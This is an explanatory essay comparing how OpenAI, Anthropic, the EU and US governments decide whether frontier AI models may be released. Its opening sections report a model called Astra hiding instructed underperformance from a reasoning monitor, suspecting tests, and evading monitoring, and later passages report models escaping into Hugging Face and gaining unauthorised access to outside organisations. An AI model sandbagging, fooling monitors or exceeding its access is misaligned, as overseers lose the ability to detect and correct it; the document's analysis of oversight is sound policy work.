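OpenAI's evidence on misuse was fairly strong. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test excluded the additional filters that OpenAI uses in its products. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet the test's criteria. OpenAI found some in its own searches and added protections against them. But it did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

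The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently at other times. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a similar comparison, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

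Astra was also harder to monitor. Testers told each model to underperform deliberately on one set of questions and hide it. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would deceive testers without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. This affects the whole framework, because a model that hides its abilities could stay below every indicative threshold.

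The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Because its time was limited, the institute could not finish testing how well Astra could be monitored when working as an agent. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the framework did not require it to wait.

The framework did not make weaker monitoring a reason to refuse release either. It lets OpenAI address each danger with "one or more" kinds of argument. OpenAI may argue that the model reliably follows human values, that it reliably follows instructions, or that monitors would catch the model if it didn't. If one argument becomes weaker, OpenAI can rely more on another. That flexibility is sensible when safeguards can replace each other, but it is riskier here because the evidence that Astra was well aligned came partly from examining its reasoning,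 which Astra had become better at controlling.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing many unfavourable results in its long system card. Six days after the release, it added a warning that a lack of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. But the card reports the decision in one sentence, which mentions the recommendation and leadership's determination. It does not explain how OpenAI weighed better alignment against weaker monitoring, whether anyone in the group disagreed, or what result would have stopped the release. The full Safeguards Report remains internal because some of it could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold test details but not the number of dissenters.

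### What critics object to

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the framework clearly better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate". It objected that the sections on safeguards gave almost no indication of how confident OpenAI must be that they work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra decision supports this objection. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards considerably, but outsiders have no stated level of confidence to compare them with.

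The Hugging Face incident exposed a different weakness, in how experts judge which cases need attention. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The experts made the same kind of mistake as an Australian officer who rates a risky project low.

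David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that month that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew how the company produced its public explanations. But a complaint about culture doesn't identify a particular error in the Astra decision, and the delays that summer are some evidence for OpenAI's reply.

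OpenAI accepts that its rules need to change. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to make this a fixed practice. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out OpenAI's safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

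Later that month, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability limits and prove that their safeguards work before going beyond each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence needed to go beyond it. Both were also unclear when Astra reached Critical.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

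Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Versions before 3.0 implied that the company would pause if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Axios describes this as a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed Anthropic's ability to control it. Version 3.0 removed the commitment in February 2026.

One argument in Anthropic's policy is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe." This could be true if the developer that pauses is the most careful one and its customers move to the others. The argument is less convincing if the careful developer's progress makes the others hurry. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also use it. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer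 that everyone did. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits is an attempt to solve this problem.

Anthropic's other argument is that severe consequences can make companies less honest when they measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a company's tests suggest a 40% chance that its new model has crossed one. If the result would be a six-month pause, managers have a strong reason to order more tests, question the old ones and wait for conclusive proof. They can accept the finding and continue their work if they only have to publish a report and add a monitor.

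The Astra case provides some evidence on both sides. OpenAI declared a threshold crossed even though its framework tied a halt to that threshold, and it could have disputed the evidence. But it formally declared the crossing only when it considered the safeguards ready, by which time doing so was no longer much of a setback. On 7 August, when a halt would have been a major setback, it said only that it could not rule the level out. This roughly fits Anthropic's argument, although OpenAI may also have needed the time to run more tests.

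Two other changes could remove the incentive while keeping the pause. Someone unaffected by the pause could make the finding, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it assigns a colour rating to a fault at a power plant. Or a company could treat a threshold as crossed whenever its experts can't rule it out, so that waiting for proof would no longer avoid the pause. Anthropic's milder consequence may produce more honest findings, but a finding that a model is dangerous protects people only if someone acts on it.

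### Risk Reports and who approves them

Under the new policy, Anthropic explains its judgements in Risk Reports, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm and what the safeguards achieve, and then assess the overall risk. This approach suits cases that a single capability threshold handles badly, such as a very capable model with strong safeguards. However, it also requires Anthropic's experts to weigh more factors, with fewer fixed criteria to hold them to.

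At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends centrally on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose.

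Marginal risk arguments deserve this extra check because each one can be correct while the total risk still grows to a dangerous level. Suppose each new model from any developer raises the total risk by 5%, which each developer considers too little to matter. After 15 such models, the total risk has more than doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08).

Under OpenAI's rule on marginal risk, if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's rule instead limits who may decide, and a policy could easily combine that with OpenAI's limits on what the company may do.

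Anthropic's policy also provides for external review of Risk Reports but requires it only under narrow conditions. Even then, Anthropic can approve the model before the review finishes. Suppose the executives approve a release on day 10 and the reviewers find a serious mistake in the Risk Report on day 60. The public has then had the model for 50 days, and the same executives must decide whether to admit the mistake and withdraw the model. If approval had to wait for the review, they would face the same criticism before customers depended on the model.

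An outside auditor also examines Anthropic every year, but only to check whether it followed its own procedures, so the public can't learn from the audit whether a Risk Report's conclusion is right. In the earlier example of a panel that overlooked jailbreaks in other languages, such an auditor would have let the decision stand. The audit can still be useful, because a company that skips steps under pressure may not notice or admit it.

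### How the two companies compare

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Fixed capability thresholds and a named decider, but "sufficiently minimize" is vague and the finding has no deadline | Named deciders and extra approval when marginal risk is central, but wide discretion over how to weigh the overall risk |
| Explainable | Publishes detailed test results and a summary of safeguards, but says little about how it weighed them | Publishes Risk Reports that argue for a conclusion about overall risk |
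| Reviewable | The board can reverse decisions, and outside testing is largely optional | The board and trust review some cases, external review is compulsory only under narrow conditions, and the yearly audit covers procedure |
| Tied to permission | Requires safeguards before a High model's release and a halt for a Critical one, but leadership judges whether OpenAI has met both rules | No longer implies a pause, and can approve a model before external review ends |

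OpenAI's written rules tie a finding more closely to whether the company may proceed. Anthropic's put more weight on explaining the overall risk and require outside review in at least some cases. The difference in practice may be smaller than the table suggests, since OpenAI interpreted its halt rule loosely the first time it mattered. Neither company lets an outside evaluator block a model's release.

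GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave Anthropic's revised policy a mixed verdict, which seems fair. A promise to pause that a company would probably break or avoid is worth little, and it can mislead governments into thinking a problem is under control. But even a doubtful promise gives employees and journalists something definite to hold a company to. When OpenAI restarted its training run, outsiders could ask whether it had met the conditions for ending a halt, whereas they can ask Anthropic, which has no such promise, only whether its judgement was reasonable.

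Both companies could tighten their rules without giving up the final decision. OpenAI could publish a general standard for Critical models, including how well each safeguard must work, before it tests its next model. When Anthropic's policy requires an external review, the company could wait for that review before approving a model. Its executives could still reject the reviewers' advice, but they would know what it was before deciding.

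## How governments use thresholds to start reviews of AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own safety rules, but they also have to obey the law. The European Union and several US states use compute thresholds to decide which models and developers their AI laws cover. The US federal government has restricted releases by both companies without publishing a threshold.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

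The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These developers must assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. Under the current text of *Article 51*, published by the European Commission, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

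The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission amends it under Article 51. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change it. The amendments postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

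The presumption settles only which rules apply. A developer that fulfils the extra duties may release its model without asking anyone's permission.

### Two invented models under the EU rules

Suppose a developer trains a model at a steady rate for 100 days, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold on day 50. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. If the developer settled its plan on day 1, it must notify the Commission by day 15, five weeks before the model crosses the threshold.

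The developer may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that under the Commission's guidelines this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The developer could say, for example, that its training method is so inefficient that the model will be no better than others trained with a quarter of the compute. A good filter against dangerous requests probably wouldn't count, because it is a safeguard and leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. The early deadline also makes the argument difficult, because on day 15 the model is far from finished and the developer can only forecast how it will perform.

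The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. But the model is already in the category under Article 51, so the developer presumably has to follow the extra rules while it waits.

Suppose another developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20% below the threshold. The presumption doesn't apply, but the developer must still notify the Commission if tests show that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the developer skips those tests or interprets the results generously, the Commission can itself designate the model.

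To do so, the Commission must consider the criteria in the Act's list, which is reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, test results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The criteria have no set weights, so two officials could consider all of them and reach opposite conclusions about the smaller model.

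A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the European Commission's AI Office to a model that the Commission may not have noticed. *Article 90* of the EU AI Act requires the panel to explain why it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the members must support the alert, which means at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled.

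The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the information arrives. The Office can close the alert without acting. The regulation requires it to give the panel reasons when it refuses to obtain documents from a developer, but not when it closes an alert. European environmental law had a similar gap until the EU made authorities publish their reasons for not requiring an assessment.

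If the Commission designates the smaller model on 1 March 2027, the developer can first ask for a reassessment on 1 September. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 provides this procedure only for models that the Commission has designated. It has no equivalent for the larger model, even if the finished version is much weaker than its developer forecast.

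### What the Commission can demand

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly strong powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, when the information is insufficient or the scientific panel has sent an alert. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

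The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives evaluators much better access than outside evaluators normally get from a company. It lets the Commission demand a model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

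The conditions for acting on an evaluation are looser. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Withdrawing a model doesn't require such a concern and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The article therefore requires more evidence for the milder measure than for the stronger one, although the EU's general principle of proportionality would still require a good reason for a withdrawal.

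A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It must first make a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a violation of the Act. Such an order might therefore be unavailable for a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. That gap is probably small, since failing to reduce a serious systemic risk may itself violate the Act.

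Developers have fairly strong rights in these proceedings. They can ask to see the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings, and they get at least 21 days to answer those findings. They can also challenge decisions in the EU's courts, which would examine the Commission's evidence much as they did in *Tetra Laval*. People who fear that a model is dangerous have much weaker rights. Insiders can report violations confidentially. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints, and they can comment before the Commission closes a case that their complaint started. The regulation doesn't give other members of the public this right to comment.

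### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models, but their breadth means the Commission isn't only reacting to scandals.

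The first serious test came from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and one at Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent formal requests. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting about such losses of control on 9 October.

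In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had sent the companies only information requests, so its power to remove a frontier model from the market remained untested.

Part of the delay is deliberate policy. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when those discussions are not enough. Talking to developers can resolve misunderstandings quickly, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also preferred discussion to enforcement.

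Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office is not unusually slow by that standard, but its pace is still a problem because AI models change faster than social networks. If it opens proceedings in December, that will be about five months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

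The Office also has few people for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

A dispute over the Act's research exemption may matter more than staffing. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU could demand a great deal from developers that sell a model but do little when a model escapes before release. A developer might have to notify the Commission about a large training run but not have to answer for an accident during testing.

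### California and the states that followed it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. Neither of the invented models would reach it. The total includes later training of the same model, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by counting each stage separately.

A developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. A developer that also has annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts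 people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Developers do not need approval from California to release a model. A company that crosses the threshold must publish information, but a review happens only if someone examines it. If a large developer violates the law, the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

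SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking a commitment that was once voluntary can now lead to a lawsuit. But each company chooses its own thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a company promises in its framework to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it had not done so.

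*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends this approach as a way to learn under uncertainty. Strict rules adopted too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. California therefore trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

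The argument for gathering evidence first was stronger in 2025, when California passed the law. Singer and colleagues describe once-hypothetical risks that are now documented, such as models that exploit unknown software flaws. They accept that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reports on serious incidents, which suggests that its ability to verify is still limited. Several people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the incident reports. They know the subject well but now have an interest in how people judge the law.

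According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office for the law within the state's financial regulator.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Even under the original bill, developers would not have needed an official's approval before releasing a model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have sued if it disagreed.

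### Federal reviews under an unpublished framework

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government early access to their most capable models. According to an article in Lawfare, the White House had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft hours before the ceremony, after technology leaders objected. One concern was that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut early access from 90 days to at most 30. It gave the work to the security agencies, although a civilian standards office had run the government's tests of frontier models until then.

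The order states explicitly that it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Companies often can't tell which users are foreign, which may be why the ban ended access for everyone.

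OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The denial may be accurate in a narrow sense, since the government can control who uses a model without formally approving its release.

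The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner found in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

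### The security case and its critics

The government has good reasons to act quickly and keep some things secret. An attacker can use a public model on the day of its release, while Congress might take months to pass a law. Attackers could also learn what to try from a detailed account of why officials feared a model. Even a secret threshold has an advantage, since developers can't easily game it.

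Critics differ on whether the main fault is the power itself or how the government uses it. Stratfor warns that restrictions on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the present system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, sees the order as a useful framework for building a workable system, but regrets that it is not mandatory.

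The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary programme was in effect an involuntary licensing system from the start. The events of June support this. Developers have little reason to refuse a voluntary review if the government can respond by taking their model off the market.

Transformer also suspects that the measure against Anthropic had little to do with security. Anthropic and the administration had been quarrelling for almost a year over safeguards on military uses of Claude. This is speculation, and the government may have been genuinely alarmed. But without published reasons, outsiders have little evidence to check the suspicion, even if it is false. A short statement of the danger, the legal basis and the conditions for lifting the ban would have made the decision easier to defend.

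The government could publish the framework's basic rules (who decides, by when, and who bears the burden of proof) while keeping its test questions, and even the exact threshold, confidential. The EU's interim measures show that a government can write the conditions for an emergency ban in advance and still act fast. The need for speed and secrecy therefore doesn't explain why the basic rules must be secret. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as part of a wider preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking.

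Courts are unlikely to set the missing limits. The main US export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary judicial review that the road safety agency faced in *State Farm*, but companies can still bring constitutional claims. When a company agrees to limit a release, as OpenAI did, a judge may have no formal decision to review.

### Three systems, one dangerous model

The table compares the three systems as they stood in early December 2026:

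| Requirement | European Union | California and New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Published threshold, criteria and burden of proof, but loose conditions for withdrawing a model | Published thresholds and deadlines for developers, with little for officials to decide | A 30-day maximum for early access, but no published threshold or criteria |
| Explainable | The Commission must give developers its findings, but need not explain why it closed an alert | Large developers must publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments | No published framework or detailed reasons |
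| Reviewable | Developers can reply, see the evidence and go to court, while outsiders have few rights | The state can sue if a developer breaks the law or its own framework | Very limited court review of export controls, and perhaps none of informal requests |
| Tied to permission | Release goes ahead unless the Commission stops it, a power it has not tested on a frontier model | No official can refuse a release | The government has stopped one company's models and limited another's release |

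Broadly, the EU requires reasons and review, but its power to refuse a release has been little tested. US states require disclosure but not permission, while the federal government can grant or withhold permission but has published no limits on that power. To test this summary, suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion plans to release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March 2027. On 20 February, an outside tester finds that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. The developer believes its safeguards are sufficient and wants to go ahead.

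In California and New York, the developer can publish its risk assessment and release the model. If it has reported its tests truthfully and followed its own framework, the states may have no grounds to sue. The summary is right about permission, but it leaves out the states' power to hold developers to their own promises. That power could matter if the framework contained a definite rule, such as no release until the safeguards had passed a specified test.

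The European Commission could forbid the release in the EU if it found an urgent danger and an apparent violation of the Act. But it would have only nine days, and the developer could go ahead if the Commission did nothing. The summary also overstates how far decisions must be explained and can be reviewed, because the EU's procedures mainly protect developers. If the AI Office closed an alert from the scientific panel, the panel might never learn why.

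The federal government could probably stop the release fastest. But it has no published rules, so the developer might not know what it had to prove to get the model back on the market, and "permission" is too generous a word for the process. Officials could also let the hospital-hacking model through if the developer were on good terms with the White House, and the public would have no standard to hold them to.
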